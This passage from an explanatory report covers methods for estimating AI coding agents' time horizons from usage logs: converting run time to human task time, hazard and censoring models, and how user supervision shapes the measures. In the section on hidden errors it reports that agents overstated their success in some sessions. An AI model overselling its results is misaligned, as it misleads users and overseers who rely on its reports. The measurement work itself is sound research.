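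### Why a better agent can have shorter runs

Active agent time also depends on how fast the model and the computer are. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual. In the login example, this would cut generation from 32 minutes to 12.8 and active time from 70 minutes to about 51, a 27% reduction for the same work. Claude Code's telemetry labels fast-mode requests, so analysts can at least separate them.

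Switching models can have a similar effect. Chang and colleagues ran a research agent on the same tasks with different models for writing and summarising. One model produced 51 tokens (pieces of words) per second and the other 21. The tasks took 10.0 hours in total with the faster model in both roles and 14.0 hours with the slower one. The computer that runs the tools also affects how long a task takes. When they ran eight copies of a coding task at once, each took an average of 54 seconds with its own processors and 66 seconds when all eight shared a pool of processors.

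Speed can even change within a session. In TraceLab, Codex's median output speed fell from about 43 tokens per second early in a conversation to about 29 near the conversation's maximum length, so the same amount of output tends to take longer late in a session.

Subagents also shorten runs by working in parallel. Elapsed time then measures how long nobody intervened, while the sum of the subagents' times measures how much work they did. SyFI adds up the durations of parallel tool calls, so its tool hours are closer to the sum. The main agent starts a subagent with a tool call, and Claude Code's tracing places all of the subagent's activity under that call. An analyst who looks only at the main agent would therefore count the subagent's generation as tool execution.

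Anthropic points out that more capable models may also need less time for the same work because they make fewer false starts. But users may give them more ambitious tasks, which makes runs longer. If average run length stays flat for a year, agents may have stayed the same, or they may have become twice as fast while users gave them tasks twice as large. An analyst can't tell these cases apart from run time alone, and also needs an estimate of how much work each run accomplished.

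## Converting agent runs into human task time

Run length can't be compared directly with a time horizon, because a run is measured in agent time and a time horizon in human time. Anthropic reported that the 99.9th percentile of run length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes, and cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours half the time. Anthropic rightly declined to reason from one figure to the other. If the agent worked seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute run would contain about five hours of human work, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that even the longest runs used only a seventh of what the model could do.

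According to METR, agents work faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write code in one go where a person would revise it and they need to look up less. Many agents also write code much faster than people do. The speedup depends on the task, so run lengths can't be compared with a time horizon until someone has estimated how long a person would have needed.

People who know the work can estimate the human task time of each run, but this takes too long for thousands of runs. A language model can instead estimate it from each transcript. The easiest method is to multiply run time by a fixed *conversion rate*, the minutes of human task time that the agent completes per minute of running. This method needs only timestamps and a rate from another source, so it is the only option for data like TraceLab's public release, which leaves out the text.

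### METR's transcript study

The most detailed published attempt to estimate human task time from coding-agent logs is METR's February 2026 study of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff. METR wanted to know whether transcripts could replace controlled experiments on how much AI speeds people up, since these experiments get more expensive as people lose more by working without AI.

The method used two models. GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent did, while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then read the shortened version, decided which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful output. METR told this judge to leave out:

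- work that the user explicitly rejected
- work that the user dropped in favour of something else
- setting up and managing agents, which nobody would do without AI
- explanations of code that the agent had written in the same session
- repairs to trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer wouldn't have

For long design documents, the judge was to count the time needed to arrive at the design but not to write it all down.

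The judge based its success ratings on what the user did next. It counted work as successful if the user praised it, built on it, or moved to a new topic without complaint. METR found that the judge tended to count work as successful when a user quit a session without objecting. The judge also evaluated each transcript separately, so it missed cases where a later session undid the work or started it again.

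These exclusions make sense for METR's purpose, which was to measure how much successful work people got done, but they remove too much for estimating a time horizon. If an agent attempts an eight-hour task and fails, METR's judge records zero minutes, whereas estimating a time horizon requires counting a failure at eight hours. An analyst should therefore ask the judge for the length of every task the agent attempted, and record separately whether the agent succeeded.

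OpenAI's researchers have done the first of these for Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5 mini estimate the hands-on time an experienced person would need for each request. The requests came from a 0.1% sample of individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. In December 2025, 2.1% of active users in the sample sent at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

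Those figures describe what users asked for, and Codex may have failed at many of the long requests. Some of the rise could also come from users sending more requests each month, which gives each user more chances to send one above the eight-hour threshold.

### How accurate the estimates are

METR checked its judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issues alone. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of times was 0.83.

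A log correlation measures how well the judge distinguishes long tasks from short ones. It doesn't detect a constant multiplicative error, because tripling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. The estimates from METR's judge did tend to be high, and were longer than the human's in most of the 34 cases. For a few days, several staff members also estimated how much faster Claude Code had made them, and every estimate was below the figure METR had calculated with the judge.

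METR's check compared one set of estimates with another because nobody had timed the same work without AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) instead compared estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from the issue trackers of open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the title and description of each task. Its estimates had a log correlation of 0.46 with the time developers spent, or 0.48 when the prompt included ten solved examples. The developers' own estimates had a log correlation of 0.67.

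METR notes that its 0.83 is higher than all of these. The comparison somewhat favors METR's judge, because a model can match a person's estimate more easily than a measured time if the model and the person make similar mistakes. On the other hand, METR's judge could read the finished code, while Claude had to guess from a short description. The accuracy of a transcript judge against measured times is still unknown.

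Rewording the prompt makes little difference to a model's time estimates. Across 1,800 conversations, Anthropic found log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between estimates from differently worded prompts. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents predict running times, found that replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the predictions by only about 3%. This consistency does not show that the estimates are accurate.

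Anthropic found that Claude made one such error, overestimating the length of short tasks and underestimating the length of long ones. If a judge estimates four-hour tasks at two hours and 15-minute tasks at 30 minutes, an agent that succeeds at half of its four-hour tasks will appear to have a two-hour horizon. With this error, measured progress falls further below actual progress as agents improve.

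The choice of imaginary worker can cause an even larger error. METR's and Anthropic's prompts both describe someone with full context, while METR's time horizons refer to newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. A task that a judge puts at 20 minutes could therefore count as 100 minutes to six hours on METR's horizon scale. The prompt should describe a newcomer if the result will be compared with METR's horizons, although none of these checks tested a model's estimates for newcomers.

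### Why time saved is not the conversion rate

METR divided the judged human time by the time its staff spent working with Claude Code. It measured staff time by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was using several sessions. The resulting "time savings factor" ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

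METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because people give agents work they would otherwise skip. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated human time in the eight code changes checked. This matters less for estimating a time horizon, because tasks people would otherwise skip can be just as hard as the rest.

The factor is poorly suited to estimating a horizon because it divides human task time by the user's time and ignores how long the agent ran. In METR's most extreme transcript, a user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 knowledge-graph tools. The judge estimated that the work would take a human 785 minutes, and the factor was 196, which implies that the user spent about four minutes. If the agent ran for two hours, each hour of its run time corresponded to about 6.5 hours of human work. Multiplying those two hours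 by 196 would give 392 hours of human work, far more than the judge's estimate of about 13.

Running several agents at once also raises the factor, which was 11.6 for the person who averaged 2.32 main agents and 2.1 for the one who averaged 1.05. Dividing each person's factor by their average number of main agents gives a very rough conversion rate of 5.0 for the first person, 2.0 for the second and between 2.5 and 4.2 for the other five. This assumes that agents ran throughout the time METR counted as the user's and at no other time. The true rates are lower if agents kept running while the user was away, and higher if they were often idle.

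### Converting the login example

In the invented login job, the agent ran for 80 minutes and the work would have taken a person 240 minutes. The conversion rate is therefore 3, and the longest run, at 40 minutes, stands for about two hours of human work:

$$\frac{240}{80}=3,\qquad 40\times 3=120\ \text{minutes}$$

METR's method would give a different factor for the same job. If the four messages that started the runs fall in four separate ten-minute windows, the user's time is 40 minutes and the factor is 6. Multiplying the 40-minute run by 6 to get human task time would give four hours, as if the agent had done the entire job in its first run.

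The 240 minutes are the judge's estimate. If it is off by a factor of three in either direction, the longest run could correspond to anywhere from 80 minutes to 12 hours of human work. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that ninefold range covers about 11 months of progress.

More data reduces some of this error. If a judge's errors are random and typically threefold, the geometric mean over 100 independent tasks will typically be off by about 12%. Averaging doesn't correct a judge that overestimates every task or estimates times for the wrong kind of worker.

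Waiting also affects the result. Counting only active agent time, the longest run lasted 30 minutes and the whole job took 70. The rate is then 240/70, or about 3.4 human minutes per active minute, so the run converts to 103 minutes of human task time instead of 120. Either version is usable, but a rate calculated from active time does not apply to run time.

Both calculations also assume that the agent did the same amount of work in each minute it ran. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a Codex conversation is more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, because users tend to start with the broad task and then refine it. Where the text is available, judging each run separately is better than spreading the total evenly.

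### Where a fixed rate breaks down

A conversion rate measured on one set of runs can be badly wrong for another. For example, fast mode would cut the login job's active time to about 51 minutes. The job would still take a human four hours, so the true rate would rise from 3.4 to 4.7. An analyst who kept the old rate would estimate the job at less than three hours of human work.

Slow tools cause the opposite error. At a rate of 3, a three-hour training job counts as nine hours of human work, even if a person could have set it up in ten minutes.

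The rate may also depend on the size of the task. *AgentTime* asked models to predict how long they and a skilled professional would take. Fable's estimates for the human were typically about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. But in one case Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, a ratio of 500, and Sol's ratio was over 1,000. On OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, both models predicted that human experts would outperform coding agents. These predictions don't establish the true ratios, but they are a reason to doubt that a single rate fits every task.

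A fixed rate is safest for comparing similar tasks done with the same product, model and speed setting. Even then, somebody should check the rate by judging a sample of the runs, including some of the longest.

### Counting tool calls instead

A faster model or computer can finish the same work in fewer minutes, but it doesn't change how many tool calls the work needs. Tool calls vary in size, though, since reading one file and running a full set of tests each count as one. In TraceLab, the median run had two tool calls, the 90th percentile had 30 and the 99th had 113.

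The number of tool calls per run also varies between products. If each user-initiated step counts as a run, the totals from Zhu and colleagues give about 7 calls per run in Claude Code and 16 in Codex. Part of the gap comes from write_stdin, the tool Codex uses to check on background commands. Zhu and colleagues report that it made up 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex calls with usable timings, or about 24%. Without it, Codex still averages about 12 calls per run.

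Suppose the login job took 100 tool calls in Claude Code, so that each call represents 2.4 minutes of human work. If Codex did the same job with the same 100 calls plus 30 checks on whether commands had finished, those checks would add 72 minutes to the estimate of human work, raising it from 240 minutes to 312.

The best-known use of tool-call counts is in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which compared a total of 200,000 transcripts of the company's own Claude Code use from February and August 2025. The longest chain of consecutive tool calls in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. Human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and Claude's rating of task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

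Anthropic's summary describes this as Claude Code going from about 10 actions without human input to around 20. The measurement takes only the longest chain from each transcript, so the figures don't describe a typical run, although the summary's wording suggests they do. The kind of work also changed, as the share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. Longer chains are consistent with greater autonomy, but they don't show that Claude could complete tasks twice as long.

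The amount of code an agent produces is another possible substitute. For one member of METR's staff, lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in judged human time. Some of that agreement arises because METR told the judge to use the code changes in its estimates.

### Measuring complexity instead of time

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring autonomy without human time. It argues that completion times reflect both the difficulty of a task and the ability of the people doing it, and that raw action counts depend too much on how an agent operates. The gap between newcomers and maintainers on METR's code supports the first point, and Codex's polling supports the second.

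Their method uses a language model to group an agent's low-level actions into meaningful steps. Several clicks and keystrokes might become "adjust title fonts and sizes", for example. The complexity of a task, $k$, is the number of the smallest such steps it contains. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which its success rate, $SR(k)$, reaches a chosen threshold $H$:

$$\text{Autonomy}=\max\{k \mid SR(k)\ge H\}$$

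If an agent succeeds on 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks, its autonomy at an 80% threshold is four steps. This is much like a time horizon, but measured in steps instead of human minutes. Taking the longest task length that meets the threshold can mislead. If the same agent happened to succeed on 82% of a few easy 16-step tasks, its autonomy would be 16 steps, even though it fails 40% of eight-step tasks.

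Wang and colleagues checked the scale by having a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels. It rated the task with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. This supports the ordering, but doesn't show that steps are equal in size. For example, renaming a file and finding the cause of a rare crash could each count as one step.

The step count also leaves out how much the steps depend on one another, which Wang and colleagues say is hard to estimate from task descriptions. A thousand unrelated math problems would therefore get a very high complexity score, although METR wouldn't count them as a long task. Step counts could still help compare agents on similar work, but converting them to a time horizon would again require estimating how long a person needs for each task.

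## Estimating a horizon from how runs end

Once we have judged how long each run's task would take a human and labeled how the run ended, we can estimate the agent's failure rate per hour of human work and calculate a time horizon from it. The simplest method assumes that this rate stays constant throughout a task, and that the runs users cut short would have gone as well as the others. Both assumptions are doubtful, and being wrong about either can change the estimate severalfold.

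### The constant-hazard model

The *hazard*, $\lambda$, is the rate at which an agent fails per hour of human task time, given that it has not yet failed. If the hazard is constant, the probability of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

This equals 50% at the time horizon, so

$$t_{50}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}\approx\frac{0.693}{\lambda}$$

For example, an agent with a hazard of 0.2 per hour has a horizon of about 3.5 hours. It completes 82% of one-hour tasks and 67% of two-hour tasks.

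Most runs end without a failure. If an agent succeeds at a one-hour task, or a user interrupts it after an hour's worth of work, we know only that it went at least an hour without failing. Statisticians call this *censoring*. Dropping censored runs would make the agent look worse than it is, because those runs contain many hours in which it didn't fail.

With a constant hazard, a run that fails after $t$ hours contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the likelihood and a censored run contributes $e^{-\lambda t}$. For $d$ failures in a total of $T$ hours, the likelihood is $\lambda^d e^{-\lambda T}$, which is highest at

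$$\hat\lambda=\frac{d}{T}$$

The estimate is simply the number of failures divided by the total hours attempted, including the hours in censored runs.

Since only the totals matter, a two-hour run can count as one observation or as four half-hour gaps between interventions. Under a constant hazard, an agent that has worked for 90 minutes is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. This is convenient for usage logs, where people often step in partway through a task.

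### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 runs cover 500 hours of human task time. Users accept the result of 700 runs and correct the result of 100. Another 120 runs end when the agent asks a question, and 80 end when the user interrupts. The horizon depends on which of these endings count as failures:

| Counted as failures | Number | Hazard per hour | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
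| Corrections | 100 | 0.2 | 3.5 hours |
| Corrections and interruptions | 180 | 0.36 | 1.9 hours |
| Corrections, interruptions and questions | 300 | 0.6 | 1.2 hours |
| Corrections and hidden errors | 200 | 0.4 | 1.7 hours |

The last row supposes that 100 of the 700 accepted results were wrong and the users didn't notice.

More data would not show which row is right. If the runs are independent, 100 failures already give the top row a 95% confidence interval of about 2.9 to 4.2 hours, which is much narrower than the spread between the rows.

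Only the time before the failure should count in a failed run. If the 100 corrected runs averaged half an hour and went wrong halfway through, the agent worked a total of 475 hours before failures, and the estimate in the top row falls from 3.5 hours to 3.3. A log rarely shows when the mistake happened, but counting the whole run adds only a small error as long as most runs succeed.

### Whether the hazard is constant

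In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) fitted the constant-hazard model to METR's data and described the 50% horizon as an agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. The model would hold if a task were a long chain of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success. Ord found that the model fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve with one parameter instead of two, but did not run a formal statistical test.

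The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was closer to a fifth. Human success rates depart from the model even more. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. The model predicts 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, although Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%.

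In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. New fits to METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter $k$ for how the hazard changes:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls during the task if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

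Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The agent completes 64% of one-hour tasks and 48% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 64% success rate at one hour would imply 40% at two. The hazard seems to fall only because the runs that last longest without failure are mostly on easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

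Running the same tasks repeatedly can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard falls within a task, a run is less likely to fail in its second hour than in its first, so one run of a two-hour task is more likely to succeed than two runs of the same one-hour task are to both succeed. In the mixed example, where each task has a constant hazard, both probabilities are 48%.

Zhao made this comparison with two public releases of METR's results and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the hazard seemed to rise for the five strongest models. In the newer release, it seemed to rise for most strong models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks are harder for AI per hour of human work, the hazard would appear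 to rise even if agents were no more likely to fail late in a task than early.

There is some direct evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs on three agent benchmarks by hand and estimated that earlier errors contributed to later ones in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, though whether a step was wrong is often a matter of judgment.

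Agents can also recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has less than a 50% chance of getting 69 steps right in a row. In the paper's simple model, though, an error only puts the agent in a contaminated state, from which it either recovers or fails for good. How long the agent runs before failing for good depends mainly on how often it recovers.

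For a time horizon, the overall curve matters more than its cause. METR's horizon is an average over tasks, so a curve flattened by a mix of easy and hard tasks affects the estimate in the same way as a hazard that really falls. Suppose all 1,000 runs were half-hour tasks and the agent failed 10% of them. The horizon would be 3.3 hours with a constant hazard and about 11.5 hours with a Weibull curve and $k=0.6$.

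That difference is larger than the difference between any two rows of the worked example, and it arises because the runs are much shorter than the horizon. An analyst can check for it by calculating failures per hour separately for short and long runs. If the rates differ, the constant-hazard estimate is reliable only near the run lengths that users attempted.

### Which endings are failures

The choice of endings matters even more in real data than in the example. The table below uses the rates of interruptions, questions and pushback that Baumann and colleagues found for Claude Code. SWE-chat doesn't include human task times, so the horizon is a multiple of the average run:

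| Counted as failures | Share of runs | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 4.5% | 15 average runs |
| Interruptions and questions | About 7.5% | 9 average runs |
| Interruptions and pushback | 50.2% | 1.4 average runs |

If the average run contained half an hour of human work, the horizon would be 7.7 hours by the first definition and 41 minutes by the last. The first is 11 times the last however much work the average run contains. The last figure would be closer to one average run if the agent typically went wrong halfway through.

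Pushback doesn't always mean the agent failed. A report that the program crashes is good evidence of failure, but a request for a different layout may not be, since the agent's version might have passed an automatic test. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user in SWE-chat an "expert nitpicker", who knows what they want and corrects the agent in detail. A language model scored 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so many of the runs that users pushed back on were steps toward a result they could use.

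Interruptions are also hard to classify. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings and found that users had often stopped the agent before it could produce anything useful. These sessions are rated as failures, although the agent might have finished if users had let it continue.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) tested coding agents with a 20-minute limit and graded whatever code existed when time ran out. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a correct solution. Counting all 81 as failures would have misclassified those 22, but treating them all as harmlessly cut short would have hidden up to 59 runs that hadn't solved the task.

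In Anthropic's samples, these were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add context it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could carry on with the help they had | 7% |
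| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

These shares make it possible to count only some interruptions as failures. In the worked example, about 39 of the 80 interruptions would be for missing context, corrections, or an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Counting those as failures along with the 100 corrections gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. Another 26 or so would have reasons outside Anthropic's list, and counting them too gives 2.1 hours. Even these counts may be too strict because they include missing context, and a user who forgot to mention something important may be more at fault than the agent.

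Whether a question counts as a failure depends on what the agent could have done without an answer. An agent that lacks a password can't continue, so an unattended run would fail there, but in a METR test the agent would have had the access it needed. When an agent offers a choice between two approaches, it could often have picked one and succeeded. An analyst who wants to compare the result with METR's horizons should leave out questions about access, but someone deciding whether to let agents run overnight should count them.

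Hidden errors are the hardest failures to find, because nothing in the log marks them. According to Baumann and colleagues, agents rarely signal uncertainty, and users typically catch errors only when they inspect the output. They also cite work by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. This is much lower than the worked example's assumption that one in seven accepted results has a hidden error, but it doesn't include honest mistakes that nobody noticed. The only remedy is to test a sample of accepted results.

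### When users stop a run because it is going wrong

The formula $d/T$ assumes that censoring is uninformative. This means that a run the user interrupts after an hour would have been as likely to fail in the next hour as a similar run that nobody interrupted. The assumption is reasonable when the user interrupts to go to a meeting, but not when the user interrupts because the agent is about to delete the wrong files.

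*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people using agents that operate websites, found that users often stepped in when the agent made a mistake or kept repeating an action that didn't work. On tasks they had already had to repeat, some also stopped the agent in advance to prevent mistakes, especially ones they couldn't undo. An estimate that treats these interruptions as unrelated to failure counts the hours before them but leaves out the failures that were coming, so it underestimates the hazard and overestimates the horizon.

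But users can also step in too early. *When to Intervene?* (2026) distinguishes an error, a wrong state that may lead to failure, from the failure itself. In one example, an agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. The agent might correct this by itself. If a user interrupts first, we can't tell from the log whether it would have.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupt more often on complex tasks. This may be partly because complex tasks take longer, leaving more time for questions. But if the hourly rate also rises with complexity, hard tasks drop out of the logs faster than easy ones, and the remaining hours make the agent look better than it is.

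Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated how large this bias can be. They imagined five equal groups of patients with increasing death rates, where patients left the study at twice their group's death rate. When 40% of patients would have survived, the standard estimate was 48%. When 20% would have survived, it was 31%. When the departure rates were reversed, so that the safest groups left fastest, the estimates were 32% and 9%.

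In these examples, about two-thirds of the patients left the study. Slud and Rubinstein usually found little bias when fewer patients left or when leaving was less closely linked to risk. An analyst of agent logs can reduce this kind of bias by estimating the hazard separately for easy and hard tasks. That doesn't help when a user reacts to something in a particular run that task difficulty doesn't capture, such as a strange command.

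### What the logs cannot show

We can think of every run as having two hidden times: when the agent would fail if nobody stepped in, and when the user would step in if the agent didn't fail. The log records only the earlier one. Statisticians call this problem *competing risks*. It usually arises in medicine, where a patient who dies of a stroke can no longer die of cancer.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that we can't recover the underlying failure times from such data without assuming something about how the two times are related. A model with independent times can always reproduce the data exactly, but so can infinitely many models with dependent times. A good fit from the independent model is therefore not evidence that users step in independently of failure, however many runs the log contains.

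Tsiatis also gave an example in which time to failure and time to interruption are related, so assuming they are independent gives a badly wrong estimate. In the stronger version of the example, the true median time to failure is 6.9 units, but the standard calculation gives 2.9. Early interruptions there tend to hit the runs that would have lasted longest, which is the opposite of what we would expect from worried users. This could happen with coding agents if users often stopped them because they had already got what they needed.

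We can still put limits on the horizon. Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A characterization of marginal distributions of (possibly dependent) lifetime variables*, studied the case in which observed failures and other stops both occur at constant rates, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If the true hazard $\lambda$ is also constant, it must satisfy

$$\lambda_1\le\lambda<\lambda_1+\lambda_2$$

The hazard can't be lower than the rate of failures we see. It is highest if every run that stopped for another reason was just about to fail. In the worked example, corrections occur 0.2 times per hour, and questions and interruptions together occur 0.4 times per hour. The hazard is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6 per hour, and the horizon is between 1.2 and 3.5 hours. Counting every stop as a failure also gives 1.2 hours, and counting only corrections gives 3.5 hours.

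Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, points out that assuming independence gives the most optimistic hazard in this range. The 3.5-hour estimate is therefore the upper limit and a poor best guess. Independence was too pessimistic in Tsiatis's example, but these limits don't apply to that example because its observed rates rose over time.

The upper limit also depends on the assumption that the true hazard is constant. Without it, we know only that the share of runs that would have failed by a given time is between the share observed to fail by then and the share that had either failed or stopped for another reason. If every task in the example lasted at least an hour, the failure rate at one hour could be anywhere from 15% to 45%. On longer tasks, questions and interruptions would end two-thirds of runs before a failure appeared. If those runs would never have failed, the success rate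 would never drop to 50%. The horizon would still be at least 1.2 hours, but it could be arbitrarily long.

Engineers face the same problem when maintenance crews replace parts that seem about to break. Lindqvist describes one solution, called *random signs censoring*. It assumes that a failing part gives some warning, and that the crew's chance of catching it in time doesn't depend on the age at which it would have failed. The failures that the crew misses are then a representative sample of all failures, so their timing is enough to estimate the hazard. The assumption about the crew's chances is less plausible for coding agents, because a user who watches for the first ten minutes and then turns to other work will catch mostly early failures.

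A more flexible approach is to assume how much likelier failure is in the runs that people stopped. Slud and Rubinstein use a ratio, $\rho$, between the hazard that stopped runs would have had afterwards and the hazard of runs that were still going. In the worked example, the success rate becomes

$$S(t)=e^{-0.6t}+\int_0^t 0.4\,e^{-0.6u}\,e^{-0.2\rho(t-u)}\,du$$

The first term covers runs that have neither failed nor stopped by time $t$. The integral adds runs that stopped at an earlier time $u$ but would have survived until $t$. Solving for a 50% success rate gives:

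| Hazard after a stop, relative to continuing runs | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 4.9 hours |
| The same | 3.5 hours |
| Twice as high | 2.6 hours |
| Five times as high | 1.9 hours |
| Failure at once | 1.2 hours |

The top row exceeds 3.5 hours because the overall hazard then falls over time instead of staying constant.

The hazard ratio can't be calculated from logs, but users' reasons for stopping help narrow it down. A ratio near 1 is plausible when users stopped the agent to take the next step themselves, and a much higher one is plausible when they interrupted an agent that was hanging. If the ratio is between 2 and 5 for most stops, the horizon is about 1.9 to 2.6 hours, a narrower range than 1.2 to 3.5 hours.

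All these limits assume that the log contains every failure before a stop. If 100 of the accepted results had undetected errors, the constant-hazard range would drop to between 0.9 and 1.7 hours. Checking a few dozen accepted results may therefore improve the estimate more than collecting thousands more runs.

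## Adjusting for how users supervise

Suppose two developers use the same agent for the same kind of work. One checks on it and gives it an instruction every 10 minutes of run time, and the other every 60 minutes. At a conversion rate of 3, these gaps correspond to 30 minutes and 3 hours of human work. The agent seems six times as autonomous with the second developer, although the difference comes entirely from the developers' habits.

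Counting failures instead of interventions removes much of this difference. If the agent fails 0.2 times per hour of human task time, each developer's 30 hours should contain about six failures, which gives a horizon of 3.5 hours for both. But this works only if the developers notice the same share of failures and their checks don't change how often the agent fails. The first developer might give hints that prevent failures, or correct small mistakes that the agent would have fixed by itself.

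*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design choice, so two products can give equally capable agents different amounts of it. Users also differ in how much they want. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. They also gave Claude Code the same two small tasks under two sets of written rules, one for an imaginary cautious developer and one for a permissive one. It checked in twice under the cautious rules and never under the permissive ones. The test was tiny, with 11 file changes in total, but only the rules differed.

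### Experience with the agent

Anthropic measured how supervision varies with experience among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

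Users both trust the agent with more and interrupt it more, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise. Users who approve each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who auto-approve everything have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

The apparent trend in autonomy therefore depends on which interventions we count. Suppose every run needs six approvals when auto-approve is off. New users, who have it off for 80% of runs, would average 4.8 approvals and 0.05 interruptions per run. Experienced users, who have it off for 60%, would average 3.6 approvals and 0.09 interruptions. Experienced users would have 24% fewer total interventions but 80% more interruptions, even though both groups use the same agent.

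Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. An analyst could test the first explanation by looking only at sessions with auto-approve on. If interruptions still rise with experience in those sessions, the change of setting can't fully explain the increase. Testing the second would require comparing tasks of similar difficulty.

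The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic published these figures on 18 February 2026, so anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. Following the same users from their first session would show whether their supervision changed with experience or had always been this way.

Developers can also hand over more of the work while interrupting just as often. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, but Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate was stable over time. The rate ranged only from 3.5% to 5.2% of runs across sessions in which the agent wrote all, some or none of the committed code.

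Approvals are an even weaker sign of supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A log with 50 approvals may therefore come from a user who read none of the commands. Auto mode, which Anthropic built as a safer way to skip permission prompts, can also eliminate those 50 approvals without any change in the model.

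Supervision also varies with task complexity. In agents that customers built on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step is impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Errors may therefore be most likely to go unnoticed on long tasks, which matter most for a horizon estimate.

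### Knowledge of the task

Someone who has used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may still know little about the current task. In its study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking their first question about the Rust programming language would count as a beginner.

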